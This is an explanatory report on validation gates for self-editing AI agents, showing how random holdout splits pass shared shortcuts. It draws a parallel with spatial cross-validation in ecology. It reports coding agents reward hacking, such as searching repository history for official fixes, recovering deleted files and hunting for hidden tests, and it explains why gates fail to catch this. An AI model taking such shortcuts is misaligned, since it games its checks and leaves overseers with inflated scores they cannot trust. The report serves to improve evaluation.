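# When held-out tests miss reward hacking because they share the shortcut

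## What a held-out gate is and what it is meant to catch

A held-out gate is a rule for deciding whether to accept a change to an AI system, such as a newly trained model, a rewritten prompt or an edit to the software around a model. Developers set aside some tasks that play no part in producing the change, score the system on them with and without the change, and accept the change only if the score meets a threshold. The idea comes from ordinary machine learning, where researchers judge a model on data outside its training set because a model can do well on its training data by memorising it.

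*KARMA* (Miao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate of this kind for an experimental advertising system at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. The system is an agent, meaning a language model that can call tools and work through several steps before it answers. It looks up a merchant's advertising data and recommends one action: raise or lower a budget, raise or lower a bid, or add or drop a promoted item. Before each decision, the model reads a folder of written knowledge (product facts, rules of thumb, constraints). Other language-model calls rewrite this folder after studying the agent's mistakes, while the model's weights stay fixed. The software keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average score on 160 cases that the rewriting process never reads by at least 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise it restores the old folder.

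### The terms

The KARMA agent earns half a point for picking the same type of action as in the merchant's log, and the other half for also getting the direction right. This is a proxy score, which is the measured score a system is optimised for, as opposed to what its designers want. Alibaba presumably wants good advertising decisions, but Miao and colleagues note that agreement with logged actions does not establish any gain in revenue, and that the logs may carry the biases of past policy.

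The grader is whatever assigns the score. Anthropic defines a grader for agent tests as logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance. In KARMA, the grader essentially compares labels. Elsewhere it may be a suite of software tests, a reward model trained to predict human ratings, or a language model acting as judge.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy score without achieving what the designers want. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. NIST, the US standards agency, describes reward hacking in that setting as models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. For tests of finished models, NIST goes by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model broke a written rule or understood that it was cheating, because a test solved in an unintended way no longer measures what it was built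 to measure.

A shortcut is an unintended solution, a feature or method that earns a high score under the test conditions without solving the intended task. NIST gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real codebases. Some agents searched the version history stored with the code and found information about later versions of the code.

A holdout is the set of tasks that developers keep out of training or search and use to judge the result. KARMA has two for each of its six product domains. Miao and colleagues shuffled each domain's records, drew 800 cases, and assigned 480 to training, 160 to the gate and 160 to a final test. This division by chance is called a random split. Most papers call the gate's holdout the validation set and the final one the test set. The two need separate names because the gate uses the validation set repeatedly, so the accepted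 changes come to depend on it, while the test set stays unused until every decision is final.

### How the gate works

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, reduce the loop to two parts, an optimiser that proposes an edit and a gate that accepts or rejects it. In KARMA a cycle begins when the agent works through a batch of 80 training cases. A program sorts its failures by type: no decision, wrong type of action, or right type in the wrong direction. A language model in the role of critic compares the failures with the successes and suggests changes, and another model call turns the suggestions into at most three edits. The software has meanwhile saved a snapshot of the folder. It now runs the agent with the edited folder on the whole validation set and applies the rule

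$$\bar{s}_V(\tilde{K}_t) - \bar{s}_V(K_{t-1}) \ge \theta, \qquad \theta = 0.01.$$

Here $K_{t-1}$ is the knowledge before the cycle, $\tilde{K}_t$ is the edited version, and $\bar{s}_V$ is the average score over the validation set $V$. If the inequality holds, the next cycle starts from the edited folder; otherwise, the snapshot is restored.

A gain of 0.01 is small, and on 160 cases two more fully correct answers are enough to reach it. Score changes can be far larger. Over 108 gated cycles, the largest gain that KARMA's gate accepted raised the validation score from 36.88 to 48.75 on a 100-point scale, after the agent had added three general rules to its knowledge. The largest loss it rejected was a fall from 41.25 to 34.38. The edit behind that loss had looked reasonable. The agent had attributed its errors to rigid thresholds on how much of a budget a merchant had used, so the optimiser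 deleted two rules and rewrote another.

Other developers set the threshold differently. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) edits a skill, a short document of instructions that an agent reads before starting a task. It accepts any edit that raises the validation score and rejects ties. In *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), which deals with agents that operate a computer through its screen, neither the search score nor the validation score may fall, and at least one must rise. An edit can therefore pass that part of the check without any gain on the held-out validation tasks, as long as it doesn't lower the score there.

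All these rules compare averages, and an average can rise even when the system starts failing tasks it used to solve. Wang and colleagues counted the tasks that a skill had solved until an accepted edit broke them. Under SkillOpt's rule, with the model DeepSeek-V4, the share of such tasks ranged from 2.5% on a set of simulated household tasks to 42.8% on a set of questions about office documents. Their own gate compares the old and new versions task by task and accepts an edit only when the wins reliably outweigh the losses. With this gate, the two shares fell to 1.9% and 0%.

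### What it catches

Given a few dozen failures, an optimiser can nearly always find a rule that fixes them, but the rule may fix only those failures. The clearest case is an item-specific exploit, such as a memorised answer, which produces a gain on particular training items that disappears on new ones. Milder cases are more common, such as a lesson drawn from one unlucky attempt or a correction so broad that it spoils decisions the agent used to get right. Reading an edit is not enough to tell whether it will help. Yang and colleagues justify their gate on the grounds that "plausible textual diagnoses can still hurt the actual target model".

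*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example of a held-out gate. An agent does household tasks in a text simulation and edits its own weights between stretches of work. It can test an edit on practice tasks as often as it likes, but to keep the edit it must also confirm the gain on reserved practice tasks, which it could not use during the session. In one session, the agent completed more tasks in its own small tests but not on the reserved tasks, so it withdrew the edit. Only one edit survived four sessions, and it raised the completion rate on separate test tasks from 41.6% to 45.2%.

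Testing whether a gate is worth using requires running the same system with and without one. The largest such comparison in this report is from Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization*. Their coding agents worked through about 1,000 tasks in each of four software repositories and wrote down lessons as they went. The gated version kept a lesson only if it raised the score on 50 validation tasks by at least 0.02. Averaged over three models and four repositories, the gated agents finished 14.9 points above their starting score on 100 test tasks, and the ungated agents finished 0.9 points above theirs. The ungated agents were up 7.0 points at their best, but they lost most of that gain as unhelpful lessons piled up. With Claude 4.6, the ungated agents finished 6.5 points below where they had started. The gate more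 than doubled the running time, from about 51 hours a run to 122.

*Skill-V* (2026) provides similar evidence on a smaller scale. When its evidence check was switched off, the system committed 46 revisions to its skill library, and 9 of them made at least one measure worse when the system replayed earlier tasks.

### A gate that worked

*Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the gate rejected a change and a separate test set showed what accepting it would have done. The agent writes scripts that operate chip-design software through a sparsely documented programming interface. A hidden test runs each script and returns only pass or fail. After each round of training tasks, the system condenses its records of past attempts into a memory of function calls that worked, warnings and useful searches, which the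 agent uses in later tasks.

The 158 tasks are split into 98 for training, 20 for validation and 40 for testing, with the harder ones concentrated in the test set. The rollback rule is more lenient than KARMA's, undoing a round only if the validation pass rate falls by more than 5 percentage points from the previous round. Liu and colleagues ran every evaluation five times, and the table gives the mean and the spread between runs.

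| Memory | Entries | Validation pass rate | Test pass rate | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | not reported | 66.0% ± 7.2 | – |
| After round 1 | 256 | 81.0% ± 8.2 | 78.0% ± 9.9 | accepted |
| After round 2 | 334 | 88.0% ± 2.7 | 80.0% ± 3.1 | accepted |
| After round 3 | 386 | 80.0% ± 3.5 | 75.5% ± 6.7 | rejected |

Round 3 added 52 entries, and the validation pass rate dropped from its peak of 88% to 80%. The gate discarded the new entries and froze the memory as it stood after round 2. The pass rate on the test set, which had no part in that decision, also fell, from 80.0% to 75.5%. Without the gate, the agent would have ended up below the 77.5% it reached with instructions written by a senior engineer.

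Liu and colleagues took the agreement between the two sets as proof that round 3 had overfitted. They are probably right, but the evidence is weaker than their wording suggests. The 4.5-point drop on the test set is smaller than the spread between round 3's runs, and with 20 validation tasks, a single task is worth 5 points. Noise in a small holdout can also let a harmful edit through. In 2 of KARMA's 18 combinations of model and product domain, the gate accepted edits that raised the validation score but lowered the test score, in one case by 3.13 points after a validation gain of 5.00. The other 16 combinations improved on both sets.

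### Where developers use such gates

In 2026 the technique is most visible in systems that improve an agent by editing the text around a fixed model, such as KARMA, SkillOpt and the chip-design agent. Robotics researchers also use it. In *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026), language models revise the code that controls a simulated robot over 15 rounds. The system tests each revision on all 22 tasks from five starting positions, and the final scores come from the same tasks, with ten other starting positions for each.

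Automated research loops have a similar shape. Karpathy (2026) published a widely copied one in March, in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for five minutes, keeps the edit only if the result improved, and starts again. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent for open mathematical and engineering problems, with a gate that scores each new version of the agent on tasks inside the search and on tasks outside it. The one candidate that grew out of the agent's own experience scored 0.944 on the inside tasks, against 0.927 for the old version, at twice the spending. Both versions scored 1.000 on the outside tasks, so those tasks could not show a gain. The gate rejected the candidate.

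Decisions about releasing or training whole models follow the pattern more loosely. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model evaluations among the evidence for such judgements, along with outside research and monitoring after release. The company took the same approach to training in August 2026, when, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs and evaluations. OpenAI's leadership makes these decisions on the advice of an internal safety group, not by formula. The case for going ahead still rests partly on how a model behaves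 in tests, and on the hope that the tests resemble the conditions it will face later.

Li and colleagues make this hope a formal assumption. Their mathematical guarantee for gated agents holds if the training, validation and test tasks are independent draws from the same distribution, and the "future tasks" it covers come from that distribution too. This arrangement is sensible for catching memorised answers, but the agents that searched the version history on SWE-bench Verified had not memorised anything. The same search can succeed on any task whose repository still contains its later history, including tasks the agent has never seen. In their chip-design study, Liu and colleagues anticipated a related problem, that an agent might solve a held-out task by copying the stored solution of a similar training task, so they cut the stored solutions down to bare function names before the agent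 could read them. That leaves open what happens at the gate when nobody has anticipated the trick that raised the score and it also works on the held-out tasks.

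## Why a holdout drawn from the same distribution passes a shared shortcut

Suppose an optimiser edits a coding agent's instructions so that the agent searches the version history for fixes, as some agents did on SWE-bench Verified. A random split puts tasks where this works in both the training data and the holdout, so the score rises on both and the edit passes the gate. Searching the history is a shared shortcut, meaning that it raises the score on the holdout as well as on the data used for training or search. The higher holdout score doesn't come from leaked held-out tasks or from chance.

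### The argument step by step

A system can pass a task by solving it, or it can collect credit that it has not earned. Let $T$ be its true success, the share of tasks it could solve with every shortcut removed. Let $U$ be its unearned credit, the share it passes but could not have solved. If the grader never fails a correct solution, the score is

$$S = T + U.$$

Unearned credit divides again, into credit from item-specific exploits such as memorised answers and credit from shared shortcuts. On the training data a system can collect both. On new tasks the item-specific part disappears:

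$$S_{\text{train}} = T + U_{\text{shared}} + U_{\text{item}}, \qquad S_{\text{held-out}} = T + U_{\text{shared}}.$$

These are expected values, so individual test runs will vary around them. The gap between the two scores is $U_{\text{item}}$. An honest lesson that helps only on the training tasks also widens this gap.

1. The gate compares average scores, and a pass through the shortcut adds exactly as much to the average as a pass through honest work.
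2. The shortcut works on a task whether or not the optimiser has seen that task before.
3. A random split assigns tasks by chance, so the training data and the holdout contain, on average, the same share of tasks on which the shortcut works.
4. Shared credit therefore has the same expected value on both sides, and it cancels when developers subtract one score from the other.
5. On the holdout, the candidate's expected lead over the incumbent is the change in true success plus the change in shared credit. If that sum is above the threshold, the gate will tend to accept the candidate, even if true success has fallen.

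Developers can keep a holdout from passing a shared shortcut by changing the test so that the shortcut earns no credit, or by not splitting the data at random. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define the underlying problem without reference to samples. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies, or ways of behaving, in opposite orders. Both rewards are expected values, the averages that unlimited testing would give. In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the three rooms equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. The proxy therefore scores cleaning the attic 1 and cleaning the other two rooms 0, although the owner would rate them 1 and 2. Testing both policies in a thousand more houses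 with the same layout would produce the same wrong ranking.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that if policies may include any random mixture of actions, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant. This worst-case result shows that some pair of policies exists which the two rewards rank in opposite orders, but not whether a given optimiser will ever reach it.

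In statistical work on test sets, a model's "true" accuracy usually means its average score over the whole distribution under the same marking scheme, which can obscure the effect of a shared shortcut. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) divides the difference between a model's results on an old and a new test set into three parts: the effect of tuning models on the old set, any systematic difference between the two sources of data, and chance variation in sampling the new set. Each part is a difference between measured results, so unearned credit that is equal on both test sets cancels out.

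### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An incumbent agent truly solves 60% of tasks and uses no shortcut. A candidate truly solves only 55%, but 30% of the tasks carry a shortcut and the candidate passes every one of those. Its underlying ability is the same on tasks with and without the shortcut, so its score is

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.55 = 0.685.$$

True success has fallen by 5 points, but unearned credit has risen by 13.5 points because the shortcut lets the candidate pass the 45% of shortcut tasks it would otherwise have failed. The candidate therefore leads by 8.5 points. It also scores 68.5% on the training tasks, so comparing training and held-out scores does not reveal the problem. This counts as reward hacking even under the fairly strict definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which requires that optimising the proxy lower true reward relative to the comparison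 policy. The practical loss may be more than 5 points, because the candidate solves only 38.5% of tasks if it takes the shortcut instead of doing the work.

The table gives the size of two differences, measured in standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measured difference. The values were calculated as if the two agents' results were independent.

| Tasks per agent | Candidate's 8.5-point lead on the ordinary holdout | Candidate's 5-point deficit on tasks without the shortcut |
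|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 20,000 | 17.8 | 10.1 |

A gate that requires a gain of at least 0.01, as KARMA's does, would accept the candidate about 94% of the time with 200 held-out tasks and almost always with 2,000. Enlarging the holdout, which is usually good statistical practice, makes the gate more likely to wrongly accept the candidate here.

A holdout needs about 2,000 tasks without the shortcut to show the true loss clearly. The smallest holdout has only about 140, and on those the loss is 0.8 standard errors, so even a developer who knew exactly which tasks to discard would learn little from it.

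With these two agents, the shortcut would hide the whole 5-point loss even if it worked on only 11% of tasks instead of 30%. A weaker candidate gains more from the same shortcut, because the shortcut adds credit only on tasks the candidate would otherwise have failed.

### Noise, reuse and copied test items

Developers who distrust a held-out score usually suspect chance, overuse of the holdout or leaked test items. Each of these problems has good remedies, but those remedies don't remove a shortcut that the holdout shares with the training data.

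Held-out scores can also change substantially by chance. In *Trace Evolution Bench*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put an unmodified agent, built on the model GLM 5.3, through the before-and-after check of a validation gate on 20 office tasks. In three successive rounds, its success rate went from 45% to 40%, from 60% to 45% and from 55% to 30%. To account for this noise, they score an unchanged agent four times on the same 40 held-out tasks and use the range of its scores as a noise band. They subtract the unchanged agent's drift from an updated agent's gain, and count the remainder as improvement only if it exceeds the band. On coding tasks, seven of nine updated agents using DeepSeek v4 Pro passed this test, but only three runs did with the two other models.

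In the invented example, a noise band would help the developer see that the 8.5-point lead is not due to chance, but it would also lead the developer to credit the lead to a better agent. Rescoring the incumbent measures how much its 60% score fluctuates. The incumbent uses no shortcut, so the lead still includes the candidate's unearned credit.

SAGE, the task-by-task gate that Wang and colleagues designed, deals with noise by comparing the old and edited agents on the same validation tasks. A task counts as a win if only the edited agent passes it and as a loss if only the old one does. The gate accepts an edit only if chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided record, so eight wins to none is enough but five wins to three is not. This protects against what decision analysts call the optimiser's curse, the tendency of the best of many noisy scores to be too high. Across 20 combinations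 of model and benchmark, agents edited under SAGE scored 8.7 points higher on average than those edited under SkillOpt's simpler gate.

But a win is any task that the grader newly passes. Suppose the invented example has 200 held-out tasks, and the candidate can solve nothing that the incumbent cannot. On the 60 tasks with the shortcut, the candidate passes all and the incumbent passes 36, which makes 24 wins. On the other 140, the incumbent passes 84 and the candidate passes 77, which makes 7 losses. If wins and losses were equally likely, a record at least this good would occur about once in 600 tries, so the test favours the candidate. Because pairing removes noise, the evidence for the wrong decision is much stronger than in the unpaired comparison, where the difference was 1.8 standard errors.

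SAGE also weights losses more heavily than wins and caps the share of solved tasks that an edit may break. On a large holdout, these safeguards would stop this candidate only if each loss outweighed about 3.4 wins or the cap were below 6%. All the wins are on tasks with the shortcut and all the losses are on tasks without it, but only someone who already knew about the shortcut could separate the results that way.

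Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test limits the error in a single comparison, and that a long run of edits reuses the same validation tasks. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the danger of such reuse with random data. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 meaningless attributes and a random label, and split them into equal halves for training and holdout. A simulated analyst chose attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both halves, although no classifier can do better than 50% on new data with random labels. Here too the two scores agreed, because the analyst had used the holdout to choose the attributes. The classifier did no better than chance on fresh data from the same distribution.

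Dwork and colleagues' solution, the reusable holdout, restricts what an analyst can learn from each test. One version, Thresholdout, compares the average result on the training data with the average on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added, and it can give only a fixed number of these answers. In the random-data experiment, this stopped the false gain. When 20 attributes had a weak but real link to the label, the analyst could still build a good classifier from them.

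Like those 20 attributes, a shared shortcut is a real regularity in the pool, so a method that preserves real regularities will preserve it. The invented candidate averages 68.5% on both the training set and the holdout, so Thresholdout would usually confirm the training score.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a leaderboard for machine-learning competitions that publishes a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, the error of the published best score is at most of the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, so even thousands of submissions distort it very little. This error is the gap between the published score and the score over the whole distribution from which the test items came. The invented candidate scores 68.5% over that distribution, so the Ladder would publish roughly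 68.5%.

Reusing a test set may do less harm than is often assumed. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had tuned their models on for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet set, but the models kept nearly the same order. Models with higher scores on the old sets tended to lose less, which is the opposite of what heavy overfitting would produce. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images in the new sets.

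Test items can leak, meaning that a benchmark's questions and answers end up in the training data. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes the usual remedies as protecting, updating or redesigning test sets. Some benchmarks draw their questions from recent sources for this reason. Memorised answers don't help with new questions, but a shared shortcut still works if the same process produces those questions. In the invented example, 200 new questions would again include about 60 with the shortcut.

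*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) illustrates that unfamiliar problems do little to discourage coding agents from looking for the answer. The agents worked on difficult problems they had not seen before, in an environment hardened against leaks, yet nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of deriving it. Some searched the repository's history for the official fix, some tried to recover deleted material from the version-control system's internal storage, and some searched the file system for a newer copy of the code or for the hidden tests.

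### When a split can reveal a shortcut

For a holdout to expose a shortcut, the shortcut's payoff must differ between the data used for search and the held-out block. Once item-specific credit is set aside, the expected gap between the two scores is

$$S_{\text{search}} - S_{\text{held-out}} = (T_{\text{search}} - T_{\text{held-out}}) + (U_{\text{search}} - U_{\text{held-out}}).$$

If the shortcut is rewarded equally throughout the pool, the last bracket is zero however the pool is split, whether by date, author, repository or anything else.

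Suppose the tasks in the invented example come from ten repositories, with 200 tasks each. The shortcut works on every task in three repositories and on none in the other seven. A random split still puts the shortcut in about 30% of tasks on each side. If one whole repository without the shortcut is held out instead, the candidate scores 70% on the remaining nine, a lead of 10 points, but 55% on the held-out repository, a deficit of 5. The gate with the 0.01 threshold would then accept the candidate about 11% of the time, compared with 94% after a random split of the same size.

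Splitting by repository doesn't guarantee this result. If the developers hold out one of the three repositories where the shortcut always works, the candidate scores 100% there and its lead grows to 40 points. If the shortcut works on 60 tasks in every repository, the candidate scores 68.5% whichever one they hold out. A blocked split, which keeps each group of related items together, helps only when the shortcut works less often in the held-out group than in the others.

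The candidate's fall from 70% to 55% is easier to detect than its deficit against the incumbent. With 200 held-out tasks, the fall is about 4 standard errors and the deficit only 1. But the score could also fall because the held-out repository is harder, which is the first bracket in the equation. We can check this against the incumbent, whose score should also fall if the repository is harder. In the example, the incumbent stays at 60%, and the difference between the two agents' falls is still 2.9 standard errors after allowing for noise in both agents' scores.

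If the grader accepts a certain kind of wrong answer on every task, no way of splitting the tasks into training and held-out sets will expose the shortcut, because every holdout will have the same flaw. Developers then have to change the test itself, for instance by fixing the grader or measuring success in a second way.

### How often optimisers find shared shortcuts

Shared shortcuts would matter little if optimisers rarely found them, and one study measured fairly low rates of use. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text-based games, such as a hidden solution file or a bug in the game's code, and had software record each use. On average, 12 models used a planted shortcut in 17.2% of runs, each made up of three consecutive games. The lowest rate was 8.5%, for GPT-5.4.

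These figures describe agents before anyone has selected among variants of them, but a gate has to judge many variants in a row. Suppose that 2% of proposed edits lead an agent to a shared shortcut, independently of one another. In a run of 99 proposals, there is an 86% chance that at least one does so. Once the gate has accepted such an edit, later edits build on it, and an edit that removed the shortcut would lower the score. A low rate per proposal therefore offers limited protection in a long search, and it does not help the gate reject such a proposal when it arrives.

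Roth and colleagues saw a similar persistence within single runs. They let three models play ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with memory of the earlier games. The models often needed several games to find the hidden solution, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Telling them explicitly not to hack lowered the rate of hacking, but not to zero.

Hacking also became more common as the games became harder, for most of the models and games, and the attempts in *Coding or Cheating?* clustered on the hardest problems. A shortcut brings the most unearned credit on hard tasks, because the agent would probably have failed them without it. In the invented example, the candidate has the same ability on every kind of task, so the example may understate the effect.

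*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a coding agent, contains evidence for both sides. Its developers noticed a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments, and they describe agents that obtained a published fix and built their own patch from it. They then had a separate agent search for exploits. Ordinary training had missed many exploits, as the objection predicts, but this deliberate search found them. The existing clean-up procedures did not cover these exploits. The developers continued until the hacking agent could find no working exploit in any environment.

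The rates are far higher when agents optimise code directly against a score. An early version of *SpecBench* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly rewrote programs to improve a measured result. The proxy score rose without a gain in the real task in 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics processors and 46.8% of attempts to improve algorithms from programming contests. These figures include gains that failed to carry over for reasons other than a shared shortcut, so they overstate how often a random split would miss the problem. Even so, they strongly suggest that unearned credit is not rare when agents optimise against a score.

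*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best counterevidence. It describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an agent that does machine-learning research. The agent improves programs using a public score, and the system accepts or rejects each rewritten agent based on its results on private data that the agent never sees. Over eight days, the system accepted seven of 99 rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then had the agents speed up GPU code, a kind of task not used in the selection, and measured how much of each speed-up remained when the code was used to train real models. By this measure, the reward-hacking rate was 55% for the original agent, 32% for the final one, and 39% for an agent that human engineers had developed over two years.

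The fall is about 2 standard errors, based on a single run and 38 test cases, and Srikanth and colleagues cannot say which rewrites caused it. It also fits the condition for detection, because an agent that tunes its programs too closely to the public score does worse on the private data. The gate therefore favours agents that avoid such tuning, and that habit may well carry over to other tasks. The gate would not have selected against a trick that raised the public and private scores equally.

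For example, one task's scoring script had a fault that made it crash on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent had acquired a patch that prevented the crash. Srikanth and colleagues describe the patch as a repair, which seems right. But the gate's rule depends only on the private score, so it would have accepted a dishonest patch that raised that score by the same amount.

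## How ecologists found that random splits hide poor models

Ecologists have studied the same failure in statistical models, which cannot cheat deliberately. In a typical study, researchers measure something, such as the weight of the trees or the number of animals of one species, at scattered places. They train a model to predict these measurements from climate, terrain or satellite images, then use it to fill in the rest of the map. They often test the model on a random tenth of the places, which they hold out from training.

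Places close together tend to share soil, weather and history, so measurements from them tend to resemble each other. Ecologists call this tendency spatial autocorrelation. To measure it, they take all pairs of places about a distance $h$ apart and calculate

$$\gamma(h) = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{average of } (z_i - z_j)^2,$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the measurements at the two places in a pair. With autocorrelation, $\gamma$ is low at short distances, rises as the distance grows, and then levels off. The distance at which it levels off is the range. Beyond the range, a measurement at one place no longer helps to predict the measurement at the other.

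Suppose researchers hold out a random tenth of the squares on a grid. A held-out square with eight neighbours has, on average, about seven of them in the training data. A model can score well just by predicting a value for each square close to its neighbours' values.

### Dependent errors and stand-ins for location

In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) distinguish two problems that autocorrelation causes. The first is that a model's errors depend on each other. If the model lacks some variable that changes gradually across the land, its predictions will be too low throughout one district and too high throughout another. Standard formulas for confidence intervals treat every error as independent, so they make the results look more certain than they are. Researchers can find this problem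 by looking for a spatial pattern in the residuals (the differences between measured and predicted values), and can then switch to a regression model that allows for correlated errors.

The other problem is that a model can use its predictors as a stand-in for location. Roberts and colleagues give the example of a lizard that spread through an archipelago from a single source. Neighbouring islands have similar lizard populations because of this history, and they have similar climates. A model that predicts lizard populations from climate will therefore do well within the archipelago even if climate has no effect on the lizards. But it could fail completely in another archipelago, or in this one after the climate changes.

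This problem is harder to detect because the climate variables absorb the pattern caused by history. The residuals then look independent, so the usual check doesn't reveal the problem. *Structure in your data can undermine your model validations* (Ecography, 2017), a short summary of the study, warns that modellers often overlook the problem for this reason.

### Blocked splits and buffers

Most of these studies use cross-validation. Researchers divide the data into several parts, or folds, train a model on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until every fold has served as the test set. In ordinary cross-validation, they assign each site to a fold at random. In a blocked split, they assign whole groups of data to the same fold. The groups are usually regions, so most of a test site's neighbours are in the test set with it. A group can also be all the records of one animal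 or all the species on one branch of a family tree.

A blocked split still leaves some test sites next to training sites, along the borders of each block. The buffered leave-one-out test avoids this. Researchers hold out one site, delete all training data within a chosen radius of it, train the model on the rest, and predict the held-out value. They repeat this for many sites and then for larger radii. The resulting curve shows how accuracy changes with distance from the nearest training data, which a single score can't show.

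### Landscapes, elk and related species

Methods of testing a model are hard to judge on real maps because the model's true error is rarely known. Roberts and colleagues therefore simulated 100 landscapes, each a grid of 50 by 50 cells. In all of them, the abundance of an imaginary species depended on four environmental variables through the same rules, but the geography was different each time. Anything a model learned about particular places in one landscape was useless in the other 99. They trained a random forest on each landscape. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions about the predictors. They took each forest's average error on the other 99 landscapes as its true error.

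Random splits greatly underestimated the error. Blocked splits gave estimates far closer to the true error, provided the blocks were substantially wider than the range of autocorrelation in the model's residuals, which was about 10 cells. The blocks had to be this large because in a block of 10 by 10 cells, 36 of the 100 cells lie along the edge, and even a cell at the centre is only 5 cells away from the training data. A single held-out cell with a buffer around it has no such edge, so a buffer radius equal to the range was enough.

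*Assessing the Performance of Spatial Cross-Validation Approaches* (Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) extended this simulation to more kinds of split. The typical error on new landscapes was 0.715, but random folds estimated it at 0.440. Estimates from random folds fell within the middle 90% of the true errors in 2% of runs. Estimates from the best spatial splits, which held out whole regions and put a buffer around them, fell within that range in about 60% of runs, so even a well-chosen split often gave a wrong figure for a single landscape.

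This simulation shows how a model can come to rely on location. One of the variables that determined the species' abundance was missing from the model's inputs, and four of the seven inputs had no effect on abundance. But those four varied smoothly across the grid, so a random forest could use them to tell one part of the landscape from another. This could partly make up for the missing variable, but only in the landscape where the model had trained.

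The two studies disagree about the buffered leave-one-out test. In Mahoney and colleagues' runs, its estimates remained far too optimistic, and even with the widest buffer only 7% of them fell in the right range. How they averaged the errors may explain part of the disagreement. They measured the true error as root mean squared error. If they averaged the errors of the separate test sets, as is usual in cross-validation, then with one cell per set they obtained the mean absolute error, which is never larger than the root mean squared error.

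Roberts and colleagues' next case used real data, the positions of 43 female elk in Alberta recorded by satellite collars. A model learned which kinds of habitat the elk preferred, and the test compared its ranking of habitats with how heavily the elk used them. The agreement was almost perfect when each fold held a random fifth of each animal's positions. When the test set consisted of elk left out of training, the agreement was lower on average and varied much more between folds. The correlations in their plot still lie roughly between 0.8 and 1, so the model had learned something that applied to other elk, but less than the random split suggested.

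The elk model already contained a term for each individual animal, the standard statistical treatment for repeated measurements, but the random split still gave too good a score. Roberts and colleagues also tried keeping elk with overlapping home ranges in the same fold. The score fell no further, so holding out whole animals was enough in this case.

Their third test is most like a held-out gate, because the score decided which candidate to keep. Closely related species tend to resemble each other, much as neighbouring places do. Roberts and colleagues simulated 50 species whose body mass depended on latitude through a simple curve, and added random variation that related species shared. They used several methods to choose among eight formulas of increasing complexity, and repeated this 100 times.

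Methods that ignored relatedness, including random cross-validation, chose the right form in only 12–18% of runs, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight at random. They usually chose a formula that was too complex, because its extra bends fitted variation shared by related species. On a random split, those bends also improved predictions for the held-out species, because their relatives were in the training data. A regression method that accounted for relatedness chose the right form in 60% of runs, and blocked cross-validation also did well. Although the regression method was better at choosing the form, it still underestimated its own error.

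### The forests of central Africa

Two widely used maps of the carbon stored in tropical forests show opposite regional patterns in central Africa, even though the models behind both had good validation statistics. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) suspected that the validation was at fault. To check, they built a model the same way from much better field data and tested it in several ways.

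The data came from forest inventories in 113 logging concessions across five countries. Field crews had measured 11.8 million trees in more than 190,000 plots. Ploton and colleagues calculated the weight of the trees above ground, known as biomass, and averaged it over 1 km squares, or pixels. They dropped pixels with few plots, incomplete tree cover, or signs of clearing or fire, which left 28,225. They then trained a random forest to predict biomass from 36 variables. Nine came from satellite measurements of reflected light, and the other 27 described climate, terrain and soil.

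In the results table, $R^2$ is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass, so 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. The last column gives the typical error in tonnes per hectare, with the percentage in brackets.

| Test | $R^2$ | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, ten folds | 0.53 | 56.5 (19%) |
| Blocked split, 44 spatial clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 (26%) |
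| Predicting the training average everywhere | – | 82.0 (27.7%) |
| Leave-one-out, no buffer | 0.50 | – |
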